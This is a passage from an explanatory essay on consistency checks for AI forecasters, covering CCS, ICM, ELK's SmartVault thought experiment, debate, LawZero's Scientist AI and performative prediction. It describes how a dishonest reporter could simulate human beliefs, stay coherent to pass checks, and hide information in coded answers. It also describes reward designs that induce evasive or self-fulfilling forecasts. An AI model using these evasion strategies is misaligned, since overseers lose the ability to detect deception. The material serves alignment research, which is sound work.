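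The trader formula works only if somebody has already listed the valid bets. Dragonevskiy therefore replaced it with a small neural network that chose among eight possible bets. Four were real, and four were decoys that can never guarantee a profit, such as pairing one statement with the negation of an unrelated one. The network received prices and surface features such as negation words, but no labels showing which bets were real. It learned to put about 75% of its budget on the real ones, up from 50%, and the model trained against it became about as consistent as the one trained with the formula. But accuracy on chains was only 73.5%, perhaps because training two networks against each other is less stable.

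The method also worked on a model from another family, Phi-3.5-mini, where it halved the profit between formats and raised accuracy on facts from 77.6% to 82.2%. The improvement on negation mostly carried over to a wording not used in training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was less stable. Its negation violations fell to zero, but one run in four collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. Reducing the weight on the trader's profit or increasing the weight on calibration prevented this in four later runs, which is too few to be sure.

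Even before this training, the larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, had another problem, which was extreme confidence. Dragonevskiy measured how far each answer was from 50%, on a scale from 0 (exactly 50%) to 1 (complete certainty). On every kind of check, at least nine-tenths of the model's answers scored about 0.70 or more, meaning they were at least as extreme as 95% or 5%. Some statements were about invented people and objects, for which the honest answer would have been about 50%. A model that answers yes to nearly everything passes checks on paraphrases and combined events because it answers yes to those too. Part of the model's apparent coherence therefore came from its extreme confidence.

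These results show that a model can become much more consistent without losing accuracy, at least on short statements about settled facts. Dragonevskiy did not train any forecasters. Applying the method to forecasting would mean finding valid bets among freely worded questions and working with far fewer known answers for the calibration term.

### Training on outcomes alone

Training a forecaster to be accurate might also make it consistent, if accurate forecasts are coherent. Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions that other models had written from news reports (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025). Most were open-ended, such as who would become the next prime minister of Ukraine. The model had to give an answer and the probability that it was right. The researchers then ran the ten consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues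 on the trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, using questions about events up to 2028.

The table gives the average arbitrage metric, where lower is better, and the percentage changes in both metrics.

| Check | Before training | After training | Change, arbitrage metric | Change, frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
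| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% | −14% |
| AndOr | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% | −9% |
| ExpEvidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% | −19% |
| Cond | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% | +28% |
| CondCond | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% | +1% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
| All ten | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

In the study's detailed results, violations fell by 15% on the arbitrage metric and only 4% on the frequentist one. Cond and CondCond, the checks most closely linked to accuracy in the study by Paleka and colleagues, barely improved on the frequentist metric. The main text reports larger overall improvements of 44% and 19%, which don't match the detailed results.

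Consistency on negation got worse on both metrics. The average loss had been equivalent to giving both an event and its negation a probability of about 60%, and it rose to the equivalent of giving both about 62%. One possible reason is that open-ended questions never require a model to give the probability that something will not happen, and only 2,000 of the training questions had yes-or-no answers. Chandak and colleagues also found that training on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on facts alone also made negation violations worse in Dragonevskiy's models, even though it raised their accuracy by about 30 percentage points. Improving a model's accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that it becomes more consistent while its answers are still far from perfect.

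Rewarding outcomes can also produce uninformative answers, as Chandak and colleagues found when they designed their reward. They began with a version of the Brier score for open-ended questions. If the model gives its answer a probability of q, it earns 2q − q² when the answer is right and loses q² when it is wrong. If the real chance of being right is r, the expected reward is

r(2q − q²) − (1 − r)q² = 2qr − q².

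The expected reward is highest, at r², when the model's reported probability q equals r, its real probability of being right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns at most 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for giving no real answer. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding 1 to the reward for every correct answer. The 10% guess is now worth 0.11 on average, and reporting an honest probability still earns the highest average reward because the bonus doesn't depend on q. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, it had no reason to report honest probabilities, and its calibration became poor.

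### Consistency in place of labels

Some researchers have gone further and used consistency to find out which statements a model treats as true, with no correct answers at all. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe on its internal activity. Each question appears twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The researchers first subtract the average activity for each answer, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives the two versions probabilities p and q of being true, and training minimises

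(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

The first term penalizes inconsistency, but the probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 every time, so Burns and colleagues added the second term to reward confidence. With both terms, answers of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, answers of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01, and answers of 1 and 0 give zero.

Across ten sets of questions and five language models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. These prompts mostly had little effect on the other models' answers, so this is limited evidence that CCS can find the right answer when a model gives a false one.

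The confidence term makes CCS unsuitable for forecasting as it stands. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, the right answers are 0.3 for the event and 0.7 for its negation, but they give a loss of 0.09, while certainty that it won't happen gives a loss of zero. CCS avoids the uninformative 50% by pushing every answer towards 0% or 100%, which makes sense only for questions that already have a definite answer.

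*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) raises a deeper objection. It proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, can satisfy the CCS objective perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version if the question contains the word "banana", and do the reverse if it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero.

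The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS should have detected whether each review was positive, but its accuracy fell to chance, and in many runs it detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, they told the model what a character called Alice thought of each review, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. These methods seem to find whichever feature stands out most in the model's activity, which is only sometimes truth.

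Even without planted distractions, the result can depend on the random numbers used to start training. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), CCS scored 98 to 99% in every run on statements about cities, but from 49% to 90%, depending on the run, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Someone without the correct answers might not be able to tell an accurate run from an inaccurate one.

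Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for more than logical consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels that a pretrained language model finds easy to predict from one another. If most of the labels fit the idea "this solution is mathematically correct", for example, the model can infer each remaining label from the others. The score for a set of labels is

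α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where the researchers choose the weight α. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds likeliest, repairs any contradictions, and generally keeps the change if the score rises. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

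The table gives the resulting accuracy. The comparison in the last column used correct labels for the first two tasks and one person's judgment of each example for the third.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Telling facts from common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot replies | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

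Training on ICM's labels worked almost as well as training on correct labels and better than training on ordinary human ones. But ICM can give an uninformative answer by assigning every example the same label, since such labels are perfectly predictable. When Wen and colleagues removed the logical rules, this almost always happened on the chatbot task, where the rules forbid judging each of two replies better than the other, but rarely on the misconceptions task.

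The labels' coherence seems to matter apart from their accuracy. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that were just as accurate but had random errors, and models learned less from them. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports the same result for labels that describe how people in different countries answer opinion surveys. ICM's labels worked about as well as real answers overall (71.7% against 71.2%), but they gave no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and made results for Brazil worse.

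ICM can only bring out concepts that the model already has. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun, then used ICM to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits this result, in which the pretrained model supplies the starting beliefs and coherence selects labels that fit them well. The process is therefore partly supervised by the vast amount of human text the model has already learned from. That text serves the same purpose as the calibration term in Dragonevskiy's experiments.

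*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and a method related to ICM that uses less compute under harder conditions. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

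Another of their tests is closer to forecasting. They mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which are neither true nor false, and checked whether the methods assigned lower confidence to the opinions. None of the methods distinguished the two well, and their confidence was comparable for both. A forecaster constantly has to make a similar distinction between events it can predict and events nobody can. Canavan and colleagues also warn that these failures would go unnoticed in real use, because people would use such methods precisely when they had no correct answers to compare with.

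### Why consistency needs an anchor

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, so training on those seven alone would not penalize it. Adding the conditional checks would rule out that strategy, but a forecaster could still pass all ten without using any information about the world. It could treat every event as a separate coin toss, giving 50% to each, 25% to any two both happening and 75% to at least one of the two happening.

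Training also needs information about which of the many coherent answers is right. For forecasting, outcomes are the obvious choice. Suppose a forecaster assigns probability p to events of a certain kind and q to their negations, and the events happen 70% of the time. Any p and q that add up to 1 satisfy a consistency penalty. If the training also scores p against outcomes, the best value of p is 0.7, and the penalty then moves q to 0.3 even though the training never scores q against outcomes.

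In this way, a consistency penalty can use what a model learns from questions that resolve to improve its forecasts on questions that don't. In an earlier example, the Democrats had a 50% chance of winning an election, and there was a 10% chance that they would win and the market would crash. To be consistent, a forecaster that had learned those two probabilities from the outcomes of similar questions would have to put the chance of a crash given a Democratic win at 20%. The penalty could teach it this even for elections that the Democrats lost, when the conditional forecast can't be scored.

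Errors spread in the same way. If the training questions come from news reports, which cover events that happened more than events that didn't, the forecaster might learn 0.8 for p when the right answer is 0.7, and the penalty would then make q too low. The anchor also helps less when a question is only loosely connected to resolved questions. If the forecaster knows that two events each have a 50% chance, any probability from zero to 50% that both will happen is consistent.

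Training on a check also makes that check less useful as a test. On the trained checks alone, Dragonevskiy's collapsed models would have counted as successes. A developer who trains for consistency therefore needs to hold back some kinds of check, and some questions with known answers, to test whether the model has learned anything besides consistency.

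## Would consistency checks expose an oracle that says what people expect to hear?

Known answers can tie a consistent model to the truth only if those answers are correct. Many questions people would ask an oracle never resolve, so developers would have to train it on human judgments instead of outcomes. An oracle trained this way might learn to say what people believe rather than what is true. It would then repeat people's mistakes on the questions where they most need help.

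### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the current camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video they would rate highest.

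Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. Both would produce the same video, so people would rate both highly. But to predict that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor would almost certainly need information about the interference with the camera. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, because the model uses it without reporting it. Extra cameras would help only until the system found a plan that faked the view from every one.

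Developers could ask the system what happened by adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers hard ones honestly.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's picture of events into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

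| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond behind a perfect fake image | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training includes only cases like the first two rows, so it gives no reason to prefer the direct translator. If the people labelling the cases make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

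Harder training cases would rule out some reporters that simulate a person, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues suggest that one person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who sees only the video, and then label the case correctly. A reporter that simulated the second person would get these cases wrong. But a reporter could simulate someone who checks for every trick that people can think of. That reporter would label all the training cases correctly and still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands.

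An AI forecaster could learn to say what people expect to hear if its developers trained it on experts' opinions about what caused a recession. Training on resolved questions is safer, because the outcome of an election doesn't depend on what the person labelling it believed beforehand. Even methods that use no human labels can pick up opinions instead of facts. For example, Contrast-Consistent Search detected the view of a fictional character called Alice instead of the reviewer's.

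### Why a false story might be harder to tell

Consistency checks might expose a human simulator because it judges each video separately, whereas an honest reporter's answers all describe the same world and so fit together without extra effort. If two thefts were almost identical but the tampering was visible in only one video, the simulator would report tampering in that case and deny it in the other. Someone who compared the answers might become suspicious, even though each looked reasonable alone.

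To stay consistent, a dishonest reporter would have to check each answer against the answers it would give in other cases. If the developers chose those cases at random, it would have to prepare for an enormous number of combinations. Christiano and colleagues hoped that telling the truth might then take less computation than keeping false answers consistent, so that a training process that penalised computation would favour the direct translator.

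They also give an example of a subtler clue. A robber tries to steal the diamond, and the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the theft. Some plans include a step that looks harmless, such as repeatedly reading the same place in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this step can corrupt the camera's software, and it predicts a 49% chance of tampering after it. A person notices the step but sees nothing special in it, and puts the chance at 1%.

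After this step, about half of the predicted videos show a diamond. The direct translator attributes nearly all of them to tampering. The human simulator answers as a person watching the videos would. That person would find tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator divides the cases evenly between them.

| What happened after the harmless-looking step | Direct translator | Human simulator |
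|---|---|---|
| Tampering, and the diamond is gone | 48.5% | 24.6% |
| No tampering, and the diamond is safe | 0.5% | 24.6% |
| Tampering, but the diamond is safe | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| No tampering, and the diamond is gone | 50.5% | 50.5% |

The human simulator puts the chance of tampering and the chance that the diamond is safe at about 25% each. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together about 6% of the time, but in the simulator's answers they almost never do. People have no reason to think that a successful defence makes tampering less likely, so they could penalise a reporter for this pattern.

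However, the pattern doesn't violate probability theory. Apart from rounding, each column adds up to 100%, and no trader could make a Dutch book against either reporter. Both would pass all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks. To catch the human simulator, people must also believe, correctly, that the two events are unrelated.

### A coherent observer can still be fooled

This limitation applies whenever the simulated person has coherent beliefs after watching a video, because the simulator's answers about that video are then coherent too. A weighted average of coherent forecasts is also coherent, so averaging the answers over many possible videos doesn't remove the limitation.

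Real people often contradict themselves, so a check could catch a reporter that copied them exactly. But training the reporter to pass the check might only teach it to simulate a more logical person, who would reason perfectly from the video and still conclude that the diamond was safe.

Christiano and colleagues think a dishonest reporter might learn to pass consistency checks, and they suspect that a strategy for doing so always exists. If it didn't, consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, but people usually need other assumptions, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories.

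It remains unclear whether the winning strategy takes little computation. To hide the strange pattern in the table, the reporter could start from the simulated person's beliefs, look for pairs of events that seem suspiciously related, and adjust its answers until the relation disappears. To do this, it would have to identify where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times would reveal that, but it might take more computation than answering truthfully.

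A smaller model might be enough, though. Christiano and colleagues imagine that a person's picture of the world has N parts, an intermediate model has 2N and the predictor has a trillion times N. If computation is proportional to size, the reporter could consult the intermediate model a million times with 1/500,000 of the computation needed to go through the predictor once. If an honest answer required going through much of the predictor, a dishonest one would take far less computation.

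This is an imagined case, and Christiano and colleagues say their argument is far from watertight. They reject any proposal if they can describe a plausible way for it to fail, even an unlikely one, because they want a method that works no matter how capable AI systems become. The counterexample therefore shows that consistency checks can't guarantee honesty, but it leaves open how often they would fail. Some check may yet give honest reporters a large advantage.

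Christiano and colleagues were most interested in examining why a reporter is consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. A direct translator's answers would match this expectation because the predictor itself links the diamond's positions at the two times, while a human simulator's would match it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find natural. If researchers could trace these causes inside the model, they could tell the two reporters apart even when their answers matched. Christiano and colleagues admit they have no precise definition of such a cause.

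In practice, they suggest training many different reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A human simulator typically fails by missing a problem, so one alarming answer deserves more weight than several reassuring ones. This works only if at least one reporter is honest about the plan.

### What the prize entries added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, invited proposed solutions from others. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, along with 24 smaller awards. A proposal could win without solving the problem, by surviving the counterexamples published up to then.

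Sam Marks proposed a check based on gradual change. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. Raising the screen takes one second in the first theft, and half as long in each theft after that. By the tenth, it takes about two milliseconds and happens between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, so a direct translator would describe them in almost the same way. A human simulator would report the first nine thefts but say that the diamond was safe in the tenth. Training could penalise such abrupt changes in the answer.

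To apply this check, developers have to know which situations are nearly the same, and the natural method is to compare the predictor's internal activity in each. But the predictor might represent the world in something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change sharply between similar internal states. The check could then penalize the honest reporter as heavily as the dishonest one.

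Many other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped another AI system with a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal activity. Honest answers should help because they contain information that isn't visible in the video. But a dishonest reporter could pass on the same information in code, for example by varying its wording or by using a secret rule to answer questions that people can't check.

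Consistency constraints make such a code harder to use because the reporter can't invent each answer independently, but they still leave it some freedom. For example, a story about the far side of the Moon contradicts nothing in the vault. Developers could exclude irrelevant questions, but the Alignment Research Center points out that whenever tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant details open, including whether anyone tampered with the camera. The reporter could use its choice among the consistent stories as the code.

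### Cross-examination

Debate is another proposal for overseeing AI systems whose answers people can't check. Two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to attack than to defend.

A dishonest debater can escape an attack by changing its story. Suppose it argues that the vault's camera is working. When its opponent presents evidence that the image is fake, the debater replies that "working" only meant that the camera was sending a picture. When the judge has to decide whether the diamond is safe, the debater uses "working" to mean that the picture shows the room. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the opponent question a separate copy of the debater, taken from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has to define "working" without knowing which definition will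 be convenient later. If the debater later contradicts the copy's answer, the judge can count the contradiction against the debater.

Consistency checks, which ask each question in a separate session, work on the same principle. Both methods are good at exposing improvised lies. If two copies have to make up ten details for a false story, and their versions of each detail match half of the time, they have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching on all ten. But if both copies always say what a person would conclude from the video, they will match every time.

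Cross-examination can also penalise honest systems. Filbry and colleagues' models often contradicted themselves when asked related questions in separate conversations, although nothing suggests that they were trying to deceive. A judge who treated every mismatch as a lie would often penalise a model for noise in its answers. And a dishonest debater might avoid contradictions by making an argument so long that its opponent couldn't find the faulty step.

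Christiano and colleagues raise a deeper problem, which would remain even if debate worked perfectly. Debate helps people learn things that somebody can explain to them. With the same amount of computation, training a network to predict may uncover more about the world than any process that has to produce explanations. For example, they say a model that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why. If the vault's predictor relied on knowledge that takes a lot of computation to explain, that knowledge might never come up in a debate that used no more computation than the predictor.

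### Scientist AI: separating facts from what people said

The research organisation LawZero proposes to build the distinction between truth and opinion into the training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central part of LawZero's planned Scientist AI, a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The paper gives requirements for such a system and arguments about its safety, but doesn't report tests of a trained one.

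The data preparation, which LawZero calls contextualization, divides the training material into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proven mathematical statements count as facts. Everything else is recorded as something a particular source said at a particular time. For instance, the data would not include the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but it could include the true statement that the Flat Earth Society said so in 2025.

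Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, consider what would happen if somebody flooded the internet with statements that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on that text would learn to repeat the statements, while the Predictor should only learn more about the people who make them.

Most human writing would end up in the second kind of record, so the Predictor must also learn about facts that nobody has recorded as facts. Whenever the data include "A wrote X", the training must include "X is true" as one possible explanation. A component called the Explainer generates this and other explanations in plain language, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. The system can then answer a question directly or by averaging over the explanations. Potash compared these two methods in ordinary models.

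Suppose dozens of laboratories report that a compound lowers blood pressure. If it does, that one fact explains all their reports, including those in different languages and from different decades. Without that fact, each report needs its own explanation. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect that facts will usually explain the data more simply than a list of who said what, and that the Predictor will learn to use them.

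In the vault example, there would be two separate questions: whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and whether a guard who watched the video said it was. The user would ask the first, but a human simulator would give the right answer to the second.

### An objective with one right answer

The Predictor's training aims at the Bayesian posterior. This is the set of probabilities that results from starting with a broad range of possible accounts of how the world works, giving simpler accounts more weight, and then reweighting all of them by how well they explain the data. If P₀ stands for the probabilities before the data and D for the data, the right probability of statement y in context x is

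P(y given x) = P₀(y given x and D).

The training objective must be zero when the Predictor gives this probability for every question and positive otherwise. This requires more than consistency. A forecaster that treated every event as a separate coin toss would be consistent but would score badly, because the data don't support its answers. Inconsistent answers also score badly, because they can't all match the posterior, which is a single probability distribution.

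The demand for consistency applies to the explanations too, which is meant to make deception costly. Suppose the Predictor gives a 90% chance that somebody cut the camera's cable, a 95% chance that the diamond is gone if so, and a 10% chance that it is gone if not. The chance that the diamond is gone must then be

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865.

If the Predictor gave 5% instead, the objective would penalise the contradiction. The Predictor could avoid this by also claiming that the cable was probably intact, but that would conflict with whatever evidence had made a cut seem likely. Each further adjustment would conflict with something else, until many answers were false and the penalty had grown.

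Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for questions this broad, so any real training objective would be an approximation. It would penalize a false story only if it tested the facts that the story contradicts.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

An accurate predictor might still have a reason to influence events. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. The safety argument depends on how LawZero proposes to remove this incentive.

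Under the proposal, nothing in training may depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. This excludes reinforcement learning that rewards desirable outcomes in the world, as well as less obvious feedback, such as releasing several versions of the Predictor and keeping the one that did best. Researchers may add effects they later observe to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of an answer if asked.

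Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance and define it through symmetry. Suppose that, before any data, heads and tails are equally likely on every future coin toss. Swapping heads and tails in every future toss then changes neither the past nor how likely each future is. Consequence-invariant training must treat any predictor and its swapped version alike, so it can't favour predictors that make heads more common. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has this symmetry. The definition offers no protection where a swap would change the probabilities, and they say the property is hard to test from a system's answers alone.

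The finished system would also have a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it would estimate how much the answer would raise the risk of a harm its designers had named, compared with giving no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds it.

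### What the safety theorem proves

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that understated them could let dangerous answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the named harm by more than a chosen threshold, compared with never answering. They try to bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

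They sort all possible predictors into bands according to their score on the training objective, so that each band contains predictors that are about equally far from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's settings are random, before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training could increase that share within a band. The theorem then states that, at every step of training,

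probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is that in every band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C × R, so the average across all the bands is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The theorem is therefore only as reassuring as the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. Neither can be calculated in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow band, because finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not confirm it.

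They argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many errors that work together. In their example, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental health chatbot, and the harm consists of making 100 healthy users seriously ill. This might require the Predictor to approve 100 harmful messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 would make any particular one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

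(1/100)^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale. It is so small because it assumes that the errors are independent, which the theorem does not. Errors on similar questions often have a common cause. If one predictor in a million failed to recognise gradual psychological harm at all, about one in a million could approve all 10,000 messages. Adding more users or messages would not make that failure rarer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors coincided with changes that barely affect the training score.

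The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance. Training never rewards harmful effects, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. Their share could increase only if being dangerous happened to be connected with something that training does reward.

This is a good argument against a Predictor that secretly works towards a goal, because its errors would have to fall exactly where they served that goal. It is weaker against a human simulator, which has no goal but whose errors are still coordinated by a single cause, since it understates every risk that people overlook. If simulating people were easier for a network to learn than the truth, training could favour a simulator even if the effects of its answers played no part in training. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a mistake would still have to be rare within its band, and that the objective would penalise it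 for being inconsistent with related statements. But the diamond example shows that a simulated observer can be consistent across a great many related statements.

The safety argument also assumes that the posterior is safe when used with the guardrail, and that the starting probabilities and the data were not chosen to steer events. Safety is relative to what the posterior predicts, so even a perfect Predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, and mistakes caused by limited data or computing.

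A simpler result doesn't depend on C or R, so it applies even if C is not small. With enough computing, the Predictor's answers should approach the posterior, and the system then becomes as safe as the posterior would be with the same guardrail. The result doesn't rule out a dangerous Predictor before then.

### Does this solve the problem of the diamond?

Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed. They argue that users can ask directly about anything the system can express in words. They also argue that a hidden process that distorted the answers would either show up in the written explanations or have to maintain a large set of coordinated errors, which they consider rare. They concede that the network might contain information it can't put into words.

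Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The corresponding result in the paper is that, with enough training, unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare among the questions people ask. An answer counts as unjustifiably confident if, for example, the Predictor gives a statement a probability of more than 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior, which is most of what a sceptic would doubt.

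The most important objection is that the Predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as "well-informed people would say X", because the data on most subjects would contain many claims and few measurements. That would make it a human simulator after all. Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would have to fit all the paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions in the data, and that the true meaning should fit them more simply.

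Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that a preference for simplicity might not favour honesty, because translating a complicated predictor can be harder than simulating a person. Scientist AI has an advantage over the vault's reporter, since its explanations are in ordinary language from the start and its data include some measurements that don't depend on human opinion. This advantage should be largest in the sciences and smallest on questions where nearly all the evidence is what people have said. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor's answers have their intended meaning, and they suggest testing this by comparing its answers about facts with its answers about what people say, and by checking whether its answers about facts stay the same after rewording and translation.

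The interviewer Wiblin reports that critics also doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, and fear it will arrive too late because leading AI systems are advancing quickly and are so expensive to match. Bengio answers that the new design need not cost more and that developers could build it step by step. The paper likewise argues that a Predictor could use the same kinds of network, source text and amount of computing as a language model, but it presents this as a requirement for engineers to meet rather than something it has shown.

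Another objection is that customers want AI systems that act, not just predict. Bengio and colleagues would put planning and action into separate software that people can inspect, and the Predictor would check each proposed action for harm. They leave the safety of such agents to future work and warn that training the Predictor itself on the results of its actions would bring back the incentive their design is meant to remove.

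## What can the checks say about forecasts that influence events or depend on a decision?

The checks so far assume that the right probability is the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast. This fails when people act on what they read. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI forecaster's estimate of the chance of a run on a bank, in which so many customers withdraw their money that the bank runs out of cash. If the estimate is below 50%, customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it is 50% or more, many rush to withdraw and the chance is 90%.

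A published forecast of either 5% or 90% is then correct. Any other forecast is wrong, since publishing 30%, for example, leaves the real chance at 5%. Both correct forecasts are self-fulfilling and can pass every logical check. A forecaster that publishes 90% can give 10% to no run and consistent probabilities to every combined question, so no trader could make a Dutch book against it. Either forecast would also match the outcomes. If the newspaper published 90% for a hundred such banks, about 90 would suffer runs and the forecaster would look perfectly calibrated, although publishing 5% would have spared most of them.

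An extra check can catch some bad forecasts that influence events. A tester can ask for the chance of a bank run given that the newspaper publishes a forecast of p, and the answer should be p. A forecast of 30% fails this check, but 5% and 90% both pass.

Sometimes no forecast is correct, because the forecast itself changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. Few infections therefore follow a forecast above 50%, and many follow any other forecast. A forecaster that gave 70% to many infections and 30% to few would be coherent, but its forecast would be wrong because policymakers would impose distancing and prevent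 the infections.

### Why the score can favour a more predictable future

The Brier score reliably rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't change q(1 − q), the part of its expected score that depends only on the real probability q. In the bank example, the forecaster can change it. An honest forecast of 5% has an expected score of 0.0475, better than the 0.09 for an honest 90%, so the forecaster does best by keeping the customers calm. But if frightened customers made a run 99% likely, a forecast of 99% would have an expected score of 0.0099, and the forecaster would do best by causing the run.

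Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank whose customers react more gradually. If the newspaper publishes p, the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The formula gives the second column below, and the third follows from it.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
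|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 80% | 82.1% | 0.147 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

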